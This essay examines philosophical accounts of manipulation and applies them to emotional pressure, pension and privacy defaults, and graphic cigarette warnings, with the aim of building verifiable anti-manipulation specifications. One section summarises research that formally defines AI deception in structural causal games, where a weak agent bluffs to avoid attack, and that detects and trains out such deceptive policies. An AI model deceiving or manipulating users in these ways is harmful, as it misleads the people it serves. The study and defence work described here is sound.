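The main objection to both accounts is that peer pressure, nagging and emotional blackmail don't seem to require any faulty mental state. Klenk imagines Mark, a horrible cook, who tells his wife Carola to eat the lunch he has made or he will hurt himself. If he means it, her belief that he might do it is true and her alarm is reasonable. In Klenk's other example, Taylor hates drinking but has found a cheap room in a fraternity house where everyone drinks heavily. He joins in because he feels he must to keep the room, which may well be true.

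Noggle's paper contains an early reply. Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and it is Gretel's turn. She wants Lebanese food, but Hansel wants Chinese, so he sulks. Gretel already knows what he would like, so he doesn't need to change any of her beliefs. He is trying to make her give his wishes more weight than they deserve that evening, which violates the norm that emotions should make facts stand out only as much as they matter.

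Nagging might work similarly. A teenager's tenth request for a phone adds no new reason to buy one, but it can make the phone seem more important than it is. The reply is less convincing when the pressure changes what the target has reason to do. Dunstan describes a father who buys a toy to stop his child from badgering him. Given how much the badgering bothers him, buying the toy may really be the better choice. Carola's position is similar, since a sincere threat of self-harm arguably deserves all the weight she gives it.

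Another reply treats pressure as a kind of temptation. In Dunstan's example, Sarah is trying to drink less, but her friend Percy buys her drinks and calls her ungrateful when she tries to decline, and she ends up drunk. If Percy has inflamed a desire that she thinks she shouldn't act on, he has violated the norm for desire. Noggle's 2025 Mistake Account develops this idea by treating a choice against one's better judgement as a mistake in its own right. The temptation reply fits Sarah's case but not that of Taylor, who has no wish to drink and may sensibly have decided that the cheap room is worth it.

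Dunstan eventually sets pressure aside as a simpler kind of influence, while other philosophers say that manipulation is *either* trickery or pressure. They all concede that trickery doesn't cover everything people call manipulation. An app that passed a check based on either account could still wear its users down with reminders, as long as it never misled them or distorted what they cared about.

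Klenk also describes influences that exploit a sound response. A politician makes sexist remarks because he expects his opponents to respond angrily and thinks their anger will drive undecided voters to him. The opponents' anger is reasonable, so their emotions don't fall short of any norm. A defender of the norm-based view could add a norm against acting on insincere influence, but Klenk points out that manipulation would then come close to meaning "making someone violate the norm against being manipulated", which is circular.

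### What a verifier must know

Noggle shows how much information his own definition requires with an example in which Smith makes Jones very angry about something. To decide whether Smith acted manipulatively, we need to know how angry Smith thinks Jones ought to be, how angry he thinks Jones already is, and how he expects his actions to change Jones's anger.

The case of the mistaken adviser has an emotional equivalent. Suppose we could measure anger from 0 to 10. Smith thinks an insult deserves a 6, believes Jones is at 2, and tries to bring him up to 6. On the trickery account he isn't manipulating Jones, because he is trying to correct what he regards as an error. But if the insult deserved only a 2 and Jones was at 2, Smith has raised his anger 4 points above the right level, so he has manipulated him on the norm-deviation account.

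Noggle's footnote also leaves open whether overshooting counts. Suppose Smith thinks that the right level of anger is 6 and that Jones is at 2, but tries to raise Jones to 9. Smith is trying to produce anger that he himself regards as excessive. Yet by his own reckoning, Jones would move from 4 points away from the right level to 3, so Jones would not fall further short than before.

Under the trickery account, a verifier needs to know the influencer's beliefs and aims. Noggle thought this so difficult in practice that he preferred to encourage people to examine their own intentions rather than set up a system of blame. His claim that influencers can always tell whether they are manipulating someone doesn't help an outside verifier, and it may not be true. Dunstan describes Joe, who undermines his wife's confidence for years and realises what he was doing only during counselling, after a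 conviction for stalking her.

It is also uncertain whether AI systems have intentions, and Klenk expects the trickery account to miss manipulation by systems that have none. Bad results alone don't show that a system intended to trick anyone. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that a model can produce misleading answers without having selected them *because* they mislead.

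A verifier using the norm-deviation account can ignore the influencer's mind, but needs to know what the target came to believe, want and feel, and what she should have believed, wanted and felt. The case of Rosa's bank is easy to check, because the verifier can look up the guarantee. Listing every fact relevant to her decision is much harder, and Noggle notes that AI researchers had long struggled to define relevance. For emotions, the verifier would have to judge how much fear or anger each situation warrants.

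### Deception in structural causal games

False belief is the part of the trickery account that researchers have defined most precisely. In 2023 Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues published a definition of deception that depends only on how agents behave. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates that definition and tests it in two small games.

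The setting is a *structural causal game*, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Its variables represent chance events, the players' decisions and their payoffs. Once the chance events and the players' policies are fixed, every variable has a definite value. We can therefore change one thing, run the game again and see what each player would have done. The definitions use these comparisons:

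- **Belief:** an agent believes a statement φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false.
- **Intention:** an agent intentionally causes an outcome if getting that outcome is why it chose its policy. If the outcome were certain anyway, it would be willing to choose a particular alternative policy.
- **Deception:** S deceives T about φ if S intentionally causes T's decision, T believes φ although φ is false, and S does not believe φ.

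In one of the games, S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S either defends or retreats. T sees S's choice and decides whether to attack. T earns 1 point for attacking a weak S or leaving a strong one alone. S earns 2 points if T doesn't attack, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. In equilibrium, S always defends, and T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S earns 2 points by defending but would earn only 1 by retreating, because T would attack.

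A weak S deceives T in this game. T holds back, as it would if it had observed that S was strong, but it would have attacked if it had observed that S was weak. So T falsely believes that S is strong. S intends T to hold back, because if T were certain to do so, a weak S would retreat and earn 3 points. And S doesn't believe that it is strong, since it would defend either way.

Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks for deception by going through every possible setting of the game. They used it during training to reject deceptive policies, and S learned the best honest policy in both games. Cutting the path by which S's decision influences T also prevented deception, but in the second game S could earn points only by influencing T, so it learned nothing. Both games have a single round, and the researchers warn that checking every setting may be impossible in larger ones.

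This definition combines elements of both philosophical accounts. It requires T's belief to be false and S not to share it, so only the successful liar among Rosa's four advisers deceives her. Other AI researchers combine the elements differently. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) restates Ward and colleagues' definition, but also separates deception from persuasion solely by whether the influencer operates as though the claim is true. By that test, the lucky liar is a deceiver too. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) leaves out intention and focuses on what a signal causes the receiver to believe. But it compares the receiver's belief with the sender's and allows the receiver's belief to be true, so the lucky liar could again count as a deceiver.

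Ward and colleagues' approach doesn't extend easily to attention and emotion, because belief and deception in these games always concern a statement that is true or false. Gretel, for example, knows that it isn't Hansel's turn to choose, but suppose his sulk is so effective that she would choose Chinese food whether it was his turn or not. She then doesn't count as believing that it is his turn, because observing that it isn't makes no difference to what she does. Hansel hasn't deceived her about whose turn it is, though Noggle would say that he had manipulated her.

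Peter could likewise know every fact about the cancelled picnic and still be angrier with Mary than he should be. A modeller could add a variable for his anger, so that "Peter's anger is above 3" would be true or false. But deception requires Peter to believe something false, and he could be well aware of how angry he is. Covering his case would require a new condition that compares his anger with the fitting level, and the modeller would have to supply that level for every possible situation in the game.

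## Default settings

Helen starts a job at a company that enrols every new employee in its pension plan. Each month the company invests 5% of her pay in a fund it chooses, unless she fills in a form to leave the plan or change the amount. Omar joins a different company with the same plan, but he has to fill in the same form to join. Neither of them gets round to it, so Helen saves 5% of her pay and Omar saves nothing.

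None of the four accounts yet settles whether Helen's employer manipulated her. We still need to know what she understood about the arrangement, why she stayed in the plan, what her employer was trying to do, and whether saving 5% suits her.

### How much defaults change behaviour

Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, compared people hired before and after an American employer began automatic enrolment. The later recruits were about 50% more likely to join the plan, according to Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*. Many of them also kept the default contribution rate and the default fund, a combination that few earlier recruits had picked. The study did not randomly assign people to the two groups, but it is unlikely that so many new staff had suddenly come to prefer exactly that rate and fund. Madrian and Shea attributed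 the result partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice.

The most famous example is organ donation. Jachimowicz and colleagues recount a 2003 study by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, who found that consent rates in European countries with an opt-out system were mostly in the high nineties, far above those in countries with an opt-in system. Under an opt-out system, "consent" only means that someone hasn't opted out. Johnson and Goldstein also asked 161 people online to imagine moving to a new state. 42% agreed to be donors when the default was not to donate, 82% when the default was to donate, and 79% when they had to choose without a default. Changing the answer took one mouse click, so effort can't explain much of the difference.

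Actual donations vary much less than registrations. In Johnson and Goldstein's data, opt-out systems were associated with about 16% more donations from deceased donors. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) describes presumed consent as one factor among many and also recommends investing in organ procurement infrastructure.

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out forms, with 73,675 participants. On average, the default moved choices by 0.68 standard deviations. For yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by about 27 percentage points. But ten comparisons found no significant effect, and in two the default had the opposite effect. More than half of the participants came from a single dataset.

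Averages like this one can be too high because journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for signs of this bias and concluded that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing. But when Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected for it in a larger collection of studies covering all kinds of nudges, the average effect fell from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. For the class of nudges that includes defaults, the average fell from 0.58 to 0.12, and it was uncertain whether there was any effect. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate for that class was 0.23, and the data favoured some effect by about three to one.

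Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objected that an average over such different nudges means little. In a *Rejoinder* on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, Maier's team agreed that the variation matters. They had already acknowledged in their original letter that some nudges may work even if the average effect is zero. The corrected average is therefore weak evidence about Helen's pension form. A verifier would have to measure that form's effect on that workforce.

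### Why people stay with a default

Jachimowicz and colleagues describe three mechanisms, and *Choice without Awareness* (2013) gives a similar list. Helen may read the default as advice. Craig McKenzie, Michael Liersch and Stacey Finkelstein argued in 2006 that a default carries an implicit recommendation. Later work found that defaults have less effect on people who distrust whoever set them.

Opting out of a default may also take effort. Chile used to let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement.

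Loss aversion can keep Helen in the plan even if leaving is easy and she ignores the implied advice. Because she is already a member, leaving feels like giving up a pension, and people tend to mind a loss more than they welcome an equal gain.

Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained raters score how strongly each study's design would have triggered each mechanism, to see which matters most. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like a recommendation or like the status quo. How hard it was to switch made no detectable difference, but few of the studies made switching really difficult, and the ratings were rough.

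These mechanisms matter to the bypassing-reason account because they involve Helen's deliberation to different degrees. The default affects her choice through her deliberation if she takes it as advice, but not if she never looks at the form. If she looks at it and decides that it isn't worth half an hour, the effort is one of her reasons. The feeling of loss is harder to place because, as with Janice's guilt about her New York trip, the answer depends on whether feelings count as deliberation.

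Suppose that automatic enrolment raises membership by 30 percentage points at each of three firms, but for different reasons. The numbers are invented, and the effects of the mechanisms are assumed to add up.

| | Took it as advice | Never looked at the form | Felt leaving as a loss | Effect that bypasses deliberation, if feelings count as deliberation | Effect that bypasses deliberation, if only reasons count |
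|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 24 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Firm B | 6 | 18 | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| Firm C | 6 | 3 | 21 | 3 | 24 |

Suppose we call a default manipulative when more than half of its effect bypasses deliberation. Firm A's default is then not manipulative and Firm B's is, however we define deliberation. Firm C's is manipulative unless feelings count as deliberation. Yet all three firms used the same form and gained the same number of members. If the whole effect must bypass deliberation, none of the three defaults is manipulative, and if some of it is enough, all of them are.

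Loss aversion may also work by changing which reasons come to mind. *Ethically Deployed Defaults* (Steffel, Williams and Pogacar, 2016) draws on "query theory", which holds that people look for reasons to keep what they have before they look for reasons to change, and give more weight to the reasons they find first. If the default affected Firm C's staff this way, it worked through their reasons, so Firm C passes the bypassing-reason account on either definition of deliberation, even though the default made their deliberation lopsided. Firm C might not pass Hanna's version, in which the test is whether an influence makes deliberation worse.

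In *The Limits of Defaults*, White and colleagues (2021) ran four experiments, one of them preregistered and with a nationally representative sample. Defaults had a larger effect when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they had longer. This suggests that people often follow a default instead of thinking the choice through. It doesn't prove that the default bypassed their reasoning, since someone in a hurry may have good reason to rely on the default as advice.

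### Telling people about the default

The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that defaults "typically work best in the dark". If he is right, an employer who wants to avoid covert influence has to accept a weaker effect. Several researchers have tested this by telling people about the default.

In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) used hypothetical advance directives, forms on which people state what medical care they want if they become too ill to say. The participants were Carnegie Mellon graduates and *New York Times* readers, aged about 50 on average. (The article gives their number as 758 in one sentence and 1,027 in another.) The form covered five treatments, including dialysis and feeding tubes. Some people received a form with the life-prolonging answers already ticked, and others received one with the answers that favoured comfort ticked. Some learned about this before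 filling in the form, and others only afterwards.

Among people who hadn't yet been told about the default, 47% chose comfort when it was the default and 30% when it wasn't, a gap of 17 points. Among people told in advance, the figures were 51% and 41%, a gap of about 10 points. As Loewenstein and colleagues conclude, the default still had an effect when disclosed, but the effect was about two-fifths smaller. When they analyzed each treatment separately, the remaining effect was statistically significant only for dialysis.

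The warning explained what a default is and said that another group had the opposite answers ticked. A reader could easily gather that the ticks might affect her choice, so the influence was no longer hidden. How it worked was still hidden, because the warning didn't say why defaults sway people. The warning also made clear that nobody was recommending either set of answers, so the drop from 17 points to 10 may be due to the missing recommendation rather than to people's awareness of the influence.

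Steffel and colleagues told some people what the default was meant to achieve. In one experiment, they offered free hot chocolate to 210 people at a university. A sign said that the drink came either with or without whipped cream unless people asked otherwise. With only that sign, 100% took the cream when it was the default and 6% when it wasn't. With a second sign disclosing the default's purpose, the figures were 90% and 2%. In another experiment, 429 online workers could earn a little extra by completing more surveys. They completed 9.6 on average when the extra surveys were preselected and 7.0 when they weren't, and disclosure made no significant difference.

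In *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?* (2018), Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues set a default contribution towards cutting carbon emissions and told people about its possible influence, its purpose, or both. The default raised contributions, and none of the disclosures significantly changed the size of the increase. This doesn't prove that disclosure has no effect, and their 2016 working paper had called the result for possible influence "somewhat inconclusive". A later review by Bruns and Yavor Paunov found transparent nudges as effective as opaque ones, but *Transparency and nudging*, a methodological critique of such experiments, disputes that conclusion.

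In the hot chocolate experiment, the covert-influence account's verdict depends on what has to be hidden. If it is the fact of influence or the intent behind it, the default could count as manipulative before the second sign went up but not afterwards, even though people behaved almost exactly the same in both conditions. If it is the mechanism, the second sign made no difference to the verdict, because it didn't explain how defaults work. Steffel and colleagues doubt that an explanation would help people resist. They compare the effect of a reference point to a visual illusion, which persists even when we know about it. If they are right, a company could explain the mechanism as well and satisfy every version of the account without reducing pension enrolment.

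Disclosure can also change why people follow a default. *Consumer Choice of Default Options*, a study of investment choices, found that people who received a disclosure were more inclined to see the default as a recommendation. *Transparency effects on policy compliance* reports that explaining how a default works can make it more effective. Suppose Firm B sends its staff a letter about the pension default. Some people who would have ignored the form might now stay in the plan because they trust the company's advice. The same number of people would save, but the default could stop counting as manipulative under the bypassing-reason account.

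### Do defaults give people reasons?

The philosopher Neil Levy argues that nudges of this kind give people reasons. On his view, an employer's choice of default is evidence about what is best, much like a colleague's advice. People who follow it are responding to that evidence, even if they never put it into words. Helen's employer has probably thought harder about pensions than she has, so it may be reasonable for her to go along with its choice.

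T. M. Wilkinson sees more room for manipulation. In 2013 he took up Raz's idea that manipulation perverts the way people reach decisions. Someone can do that deliberately and still leave the other person free to choose differently, so Helen's employer may have manipulated her even though she could have left the plan.

The evidence supports Levy up to a point. If people follow defaults less when they distrust whoever set them, they are treating defaults somewhat like advice. But the people Loewenstein and colleagues warned knew that another group had the opposite answers ticked, so the ticks on their own form were no evidence about which treatments to want. The default still had an effect of about 10 points. Levy could reply that these people were following a habit that usually serves them well. That may make their behaviour understandable, but the ticks still gave them no reason to prefer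 one treatment to another.

I think Levy is right about part of the effect of some defaults, and that the size of that part has to be measured in each case. It would be most of the effect at Firm A and very little of it at Firm B. Even at Firm A, his argument answers only the charge that the default bypasses reason. An employer could still exploit its staff's trust by recommending a bad plan, and the staff would then be responding to a misleading reason.

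### The employer's motives and the employee's interests

On the trickery account, whether the default is manipulative depends on what Helen's employer thinks she ought to believe and want. If the employer thinks she ought to save and hopes the default will lead her to do so, it isn't trying to produce anything it regards as faulty. Klenk makes this point about the cafeteria manager, who wants people to eat well and at most tolerates the poor reasoning that gets them there.

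A slightly different employer would be manipulative. Suppose it thinks 5% is far too little for a decent pension, but sets the default there because it has to match whatever employees pay in. It expects staff to take 5% as advice, as many employees in Madrian and Shea's study apparently did. It is then trying to make them believe something it regards as false. A well-meaning employer could also violate the norm for attention if it chose the default so that staff wouldn't think about their lower take-home pay, even though it regarded the lower pay as relevant to their decision.

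On the norm-deviation account, whether the default manipulates Helen depends on her circumstances, not on the employer's motives. Her colleague Ravi owes money on a credit card at 30% interest and would do better to pay that off first. If the default convinces both of them that saving 5% is right for them, Helen's belief is true and Ravi's is false. The employer has therefore manipulated Ravi but not Helen, even though it gave them the same form with the same good intentions.

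Neither the trickery account nor the norm-deviation account deals well with pure inertia. If Ravi never thinks about the pension at all, he may acquire no new belief, desire or emotion that could be faulty. He also can't have attended to the wrong facts when deciding, because he didn't decide anything. He still loses 5% of his pay. At Firm B, most of the effect came from people who never looked at the form. Under the bypassing-reason account, this can count as manipulation, while the other two accounts may have nothing to apply to.

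### A privacy default

Software companies also set defaults, often with less regard for the user's interests. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) argues that much of the influence in AI products is built into default settings, automatic suggestions and the conversation itself, and that a focus on visible interface tricks misses it.

A hypothetical chatbot shares its users' conversations with advertisers unless they switch this off. Nadia uses it every day and has never opened the settings menu. Whether the influence is hidden from her depends on what counts as being able to discover it "easily". She could find the switch in a minute if she looked, but nothing in her conversations with the chatbot gives her a reason to look.

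The bypassing-reason account is more likely to count this default as manipulative than Firm A's pension default. If Nadia doesn't trust the company, she won't take its settings as advice, so inertia probably accounts for more of the effect. On the trickery account, the verdict depends on what the product manager was thinking. If he expected users to object on reflection and chose the default to keep them from thinking about it, he is trying to keep a fact he considers relevant out of their decision. If he thinks targeted advertisements are good for them, he probably isn't manipulating anyone. The norm-deviation account can still count the default as manipulative if it leaves Nadia with the false belief that her conversations are private.

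If the default were reversed, so that the chatbot shared nothing unless Nadia switched sharing on, inertia and loss aversion could work just as well. If she knows no more about the reversed default and it has the same mix of mechanisms, the covert-influence and bypassing-reason accounts give both defaults the same verdict. The trickery and norm-deviation accounts can distinguish the two, because their verdicts depend on what the manager thinks users should believe or on what is actually true.

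Steffel and colleagues asked 363 students to imagine joining a social network and to make 20 choices about what to share with whom. Students shared 6.4 items on average when the network shared everything by default and 4.8 when it shared nothing by default. Disclosing the default's intended effect made no detectable difference. The experiment supports equally well the claim that the first default increased sharing and the claim that the second reduced it.

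A verifier who examined only the default could also miss what the company does next. Lauren Willis, a law professor, argues that protective defaults are unlikely to work when firms have the motive and the means to get people to opt out, unless regulation backs them up. A chatbot could start with sharing switched off and then ask Nadia every morning to turn it on.

### When some default is unavoidable

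Helen's employer has to either put people who ignore the form in the plan or leave them out, and either choice affects how many of them save. Some defenders of nudges conclude that choosing one deliberately can't be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the argument with a doctor describing an operation. She must give the survival rate or the death rate, and if she gives both, she has to say one first.

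The encyclopedia's reply is the case of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a subway train so crowded that passengers can't avoid bumping into each other. Jones notices a rival for the same job standing by the door and deliberately bumps him off the train just as the door closes. Jones is still to blame, even though some bumping was unavoidable.

The reply refutes the argument as stated, since an influence isn't innocent merely because some influence was inevitable. But Jones could have stood still, and Helen's employer has no equivalent option. Choosing the default by tossing a coin might come closest. That would remove the intention to steer people towards saving, which matters under Susser and colleagues' full definition and the trickery account. But the default would still influence people. When Loewenstein and colleagues assigned defaults at random, the ticks still changed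 people's answers.

Employers can sometimes avoid a default by making everyone choose. *Putting public policy defaults to the test* notes that Thaler and Sunstein favoured this for organ donation. Steffel and colleagues found that a forced choice makes people less drawn to one option, because they consider both sides. But a forced choice works only if the organisation can withhold something until people answer. A chatbot can stay locked until Nadia picks a setting, whereas an organ registry can't make a dying patient fill in a form. When Virginia required people to choose, about 24% of the first million answered that they were undecided, and the state still had to treat them one way or the other.

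### Choosing a baseline

This creates a problem for anyone writing a specification. Let d be a default, d′ any other default that the system could have set, and Y the person's choice. One natural predicate, based on the bypassing-reason account, makes d manipulative if for some d′ and some state of deliberation δ

P(Y | do(d), do(D = δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(d′), do(D = δ)).

If this is true of d compared with d′, it is also true of d′ compared with d. So if opting in and opting out are the only possible defaults and they lead to different results, both are manipulative. A system that has to set one of them in every conversation cannot satisfy a specification that forbids manipulation, so in the notation used earlier, ψ(π, m) is 0 for every policy π. This result doesn't help us decide which default is better.

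To solve this problem, we choose a baseline, b, and compare each default only with that. Johnson and Goldstein's online experiment shows how much the result depends on which baseline we choose. Suppose we flag a default if it moves consent by more than 5 percentage points from the baseline. For simplicity, the table uses the default's whole effect, not just the part that bypasses deliberation.

| Baseline | Opt-in form (42% consent) | Opt-out form (82% consent) |
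|---|---|---|
| Opt-in form (42%) | 0 points, allowed | 40 points, flagged |
| Forced choice (79%) | 37 points, flagged | 3 points, allowed |
| Random choice between the two forms (62%) | 20 points, flagged | 20 points, flagged |

An opponent of presumed consent could prove that it is manipulative by taking the opt-in form as the baseline, while a supporter could prove the opposite from the same data by using forced choice. A random baseline brings back the original problem, unless the system itself is allowed to choose at random.

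Lawyers have long faced a similar choice. *Rethinking Nudge* (Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, 2020) contrasts the "mimicking" defaults of classic work on contracts with the more recent enthusiasm for "sticky" ones. A mimicking default gives people what most of them would have chosen, while policymakers use a sticky one to promote goals such as saving or organ donation. What most people would choose is an attractive baseline, but someone has to find out what that is. If people have no opinion about pensions until they are asked, their answers may depend on how they are asked.

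A system might satisfy the covert-influence account by disclosing its defaults, at least if that account only requires the system to reveal that it is influencing the user, or why. It could satisfy the trickery account by setting only defaults it considers right for the user, if it has such views at all.

The norm-deviation account is harder to satisfy, because people differ. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, of whom 7,000 ought to be in the pension plan and 3,000 ought not to be. Half of each group assume that the company's default is right for them. Automatic enrolment would leave 1,500 people with a false belief, and leaving everyone out would leave 3,500 with one. The specification would have to allow at least 1,500 false beliefs or let the company set different defaults for different people, an approach that *Smart Defaults* recommends. The company could then leave Ravi out of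 the plan, but only if it knew about his credit card debt.

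## Emotional appeals that are accurate

A photograph on a cigarette packet works by upsetting the smoker, so he has to see it, whereas defaults often work on people who never look at them. The photograph may show a real smoker's diseased lung, with a caption that correctly says cigarettes cause fatal lung disease. Most smokers have heard this many times, so they learn very little from the packet. A charity letter can likewise give a hungry girl's real name, show her face and describe her situation correctly to readers who already know that many children go hungry.

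The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article opens with a list of manipulative tactics, one of which closely resembles the warning on the cigarette packet. Irving draws Tonya's attention to something she fears about her plan, and heightens the fear to change her mind. Yet the same article later uses graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking as an example of influence that is "not obviously manipulative". If both judgements are right, some feature must separate the packet from Irving's tactic, and the four accounts differ on what it is.

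### What the pictures do to smokers

In *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings*, a meta-analysis of experiments, picture warnings did better than text warnings on 20 of 25 outcomes, including intention to quit. But intending to quit is easier than quitting. In *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016) followed 2,149 adult smokers in California and North Carolina for four weeks. They randomly assigned each smoker either a text warning on the side of the pack or a picture warning on the top half of the front and back. The smokers brought in their own cigarettes each week, and staff put the labels on the packs.

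In the picture group, 40% said they had tried to quit, which meant stopping for at least a day, compared with 34% in the text group. By the end, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group reported a week without smoking. The picture labels were also bigger, more prominent and differently worded, so the trial can't show how much of the 6-point gap in quit attempts came from the image itself.

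The picture group felt more fear and thought more about the harms of smoking, but rated their own chance of harm about the same as the text group did. Brewer, Parada and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Why Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings Increase Quit Attempts*, reanalyzed the data to find out how the labels led to quit attempts. Perceived risk explained none of the effect, and other beliefs and attitudes explained little of it. Attention, unpleasant feelings, conversations and thinking about the warning did explain it. Smokers with picture labels also tried harder to avoid seeing them, and those who avoided them made *more* attempts to quit.

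A longer trial was less encouraging. Strong, Pierce and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions*, studied daily smokers who were not ready to quit. After three months, the pictures had made them think more about quitting but had not led them to quit or cut down.

Evans, Peters and colleagues (2015), in *Graphic Warning Labels Elicit Affective and Thoughtful Responses from Smokers*, tested whether pictures prompt thought as well as feeling. For four weeks, they gave 293 smokers in Philadelphia and Columbus free packs of their usual brand. Each smoker's packs carried either a short text warning, the same text with a picture, or the text and picture with an extra sentence about the risk from every cigarette. They analysed the 244 smokers who finished the trial and met its conditions.

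After a week, the picture groups felt worse about smoking than the text group did, averaging 5.30 and 5.09 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.52. A score of 4 meant that the packaging had made no difference. The picture groups had also looked more closely at the warnings (3.70 and 3.84 out of 5, compared with 3.32). At the end they remembered more of the labels' content, though the picture labels also had more to remember.

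So the pictures did prompt people to look, but it is less clear that looking changed their judgement. The three groups didn't differ significantly in perceived risk, intention to quit or the number of smoking-related diseases they could name. Evans and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that divides the pictures' influence on intentions into separate routes. Only the relative sizes of these effects matter here, not their units.

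| Route from the picture to the intention to quit | Estimated size |
|---|---|
| Feeling worse about smoking | 0.079 |
| Feeling worse, then seeing smoking as riskier | 0.050 |
| Feeling worse, then finding the warning more believable, then seeing smoking as riskier | 0.018 |
| Feeling worse, then looking closely at the warning, then finding it more believable, then seeing smoking as riskier | 0.009 |

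About half of the total effect goes directly from feeling to intention, and about 6% goes through a close look at the warning. These figures need caution because the picture groups' average intention to quit was slightly lower than the text group's, so the model divides up an effect that the trial didn't detect overall. The researchers also measured feelings and close looking at the same visit, and inferred that feelings came first because a model with the opposite order fitted the data less well.

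### What the smoker and the donor can see

A picture that covers half the front of a packet is hard to miss, and smokers know that whoever required it wants them to quit. The warning is therefore not manipulative under the covert-influence account if manipulation requires hiding the influence or the intent behind it. The trial was slightly less open than a public law would be, because Brewer and colleagues told participants that they were studying how smokers understand the labels, when their main outcome was attempts to quit.

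If the smoker must also know how the picture works, the verdict depends on how much detail he has to understand. He probably knows that it works by disgusting him, but he probably doesn't know that it won't change his estimate of the risk. Researchers didn't know this either, since the results contradicted predictions from several theories of health behaviour. If a target must understand an appeal in this much detail, nobody could have made the warnings non-manipulative in 2014, however honest they were. Requiring a rougher understanding is more reasonable, but a specification would have to state how rough.

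A donor can likewise see that a charity's letter is meant to arouse pity and raise money, without knowing that a description of one child may bring in more than a description of a famine. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, tested what happens when donors do know. They paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 for an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters gave figures about hunger in Africa. Others had a photograph and short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old from Mali. Half the participants first read a brief lesson explaining that specific victims usually get a stronger reaction than statistics.

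| | Average gift after the letter with figures | Average gift after the letter about Rokia |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $1.17 | $2.83 |
| Lesson first | $1.26 | $1.36 |

The lesson explained how the appeal worked, and Rokia's advantage almost disappeared. Defaults mostly kept working after they were disclosed. An employer could therefore explain its pension default without losing much enrolment, whereas a charity that explained its letter might lose half the income the letter brings in.

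That conclusion depends on the effect being real. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a 2024 study in which Maier and colleagues tried to replicate the work and failed. They found that focusing on an identified victim explained 0.000 of the variation in their results, with an upper confidence limit of 0.003. Pooled results from older experiments had suggested a small effect that was most reliable for a photograph of one poor child, the kind of appeal Small and colleagues used.

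The failed replication matters more on some accounts than on others. If the photograph changes neither what donors give nor how they feel, it hasn't bypassed anyone's deliberation or distorted anyone's pity. But on the trickery account, a fundraiser who chose the photograph hoping to produce excessive pity has still acted manipulatively.

### Which emotions count as reasons?

On the loose reading of bypassing, the packet and the letter are both manipulative because they bring something non-rational into the decision. The obvious way to avoid this conclusion is to count emotion as part of reason. Brewer argues this against judges who had objected to the pictures, saying "Feelings add meaning to facts" in UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Picture warnings on cigarette packs change behavior because they are upsetting* (2018).

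There is a good case for the repair. Evans and colleagues describe emotion as a spotlight that directs people to relevant information, which then guides their judgement. Noggle borrows a similar idea from the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, who thinks emotions determine which facts we notice and which questions we ask. For example, fear makes us attend to an approaching tornado, and without that fear we would reason worse about the tornado.

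The repair also changes the result of the fixed-deliberation test, as it did for Firm C's pension default. If deliberation includes only the smoker's estimate of the risk, the pictures' entire effect in Brewer and colleagues' trial bypassed it. If deliberation also includes thinking about the harms, some of the effect passed through it. If it includes fear and disgust as well, probably most of the effect did.

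But if every emotion counts as a reason, Iago doesn't bypass Othello's reason when he provokes Othello's jealousy. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of the bypassing-reason account must say which emotional appeals are rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is close to the question the account was supposed to answer.

A defender could require the emotion to rest on true beliefs. That rules out Othello's jealousy, since Desdemona has been faithful, but it allows an appeal based on any true story, however one-sided. Requiring the emotion to be in proportion to the facts is stricter, but that is the norm-deviation account's standard. Requiring the influencer to *think* the emotion is in proportion is the trickery account's standard.

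Another possible standard comes from the political theorist Keith Dowding, whose conditions for good democratic persuasion forbid appeals to emotions that the persuader doesn't share. Suppose a fundraiser has seen so many photographs of hungry children that she no longer feels anything, but still believes that donors should. She breaks Dowding's rule, but on Noggle's view she isn't manipulating anyone. The verdict in hard cases will depend on which standard the defender picks, and very little on the idea of bypassing.

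American courts have considered a version of this argument. A 2009 law required picture warnings, the Food and Drug Administration proposed nine images, and tobacco companies sued. Under American constitutional law, the government can more easily make a company print "purely factual and uncontroversial" information than other messages. In 2011, a court in Washington treated the emotional response as "an objective wholly apart from" providing such information. In 2012, the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit rejected the nine images, calling them "unabashed attempts to evoke emotion". It added that the agency had "not provided a shred of evidence" that they would reduce smoking.

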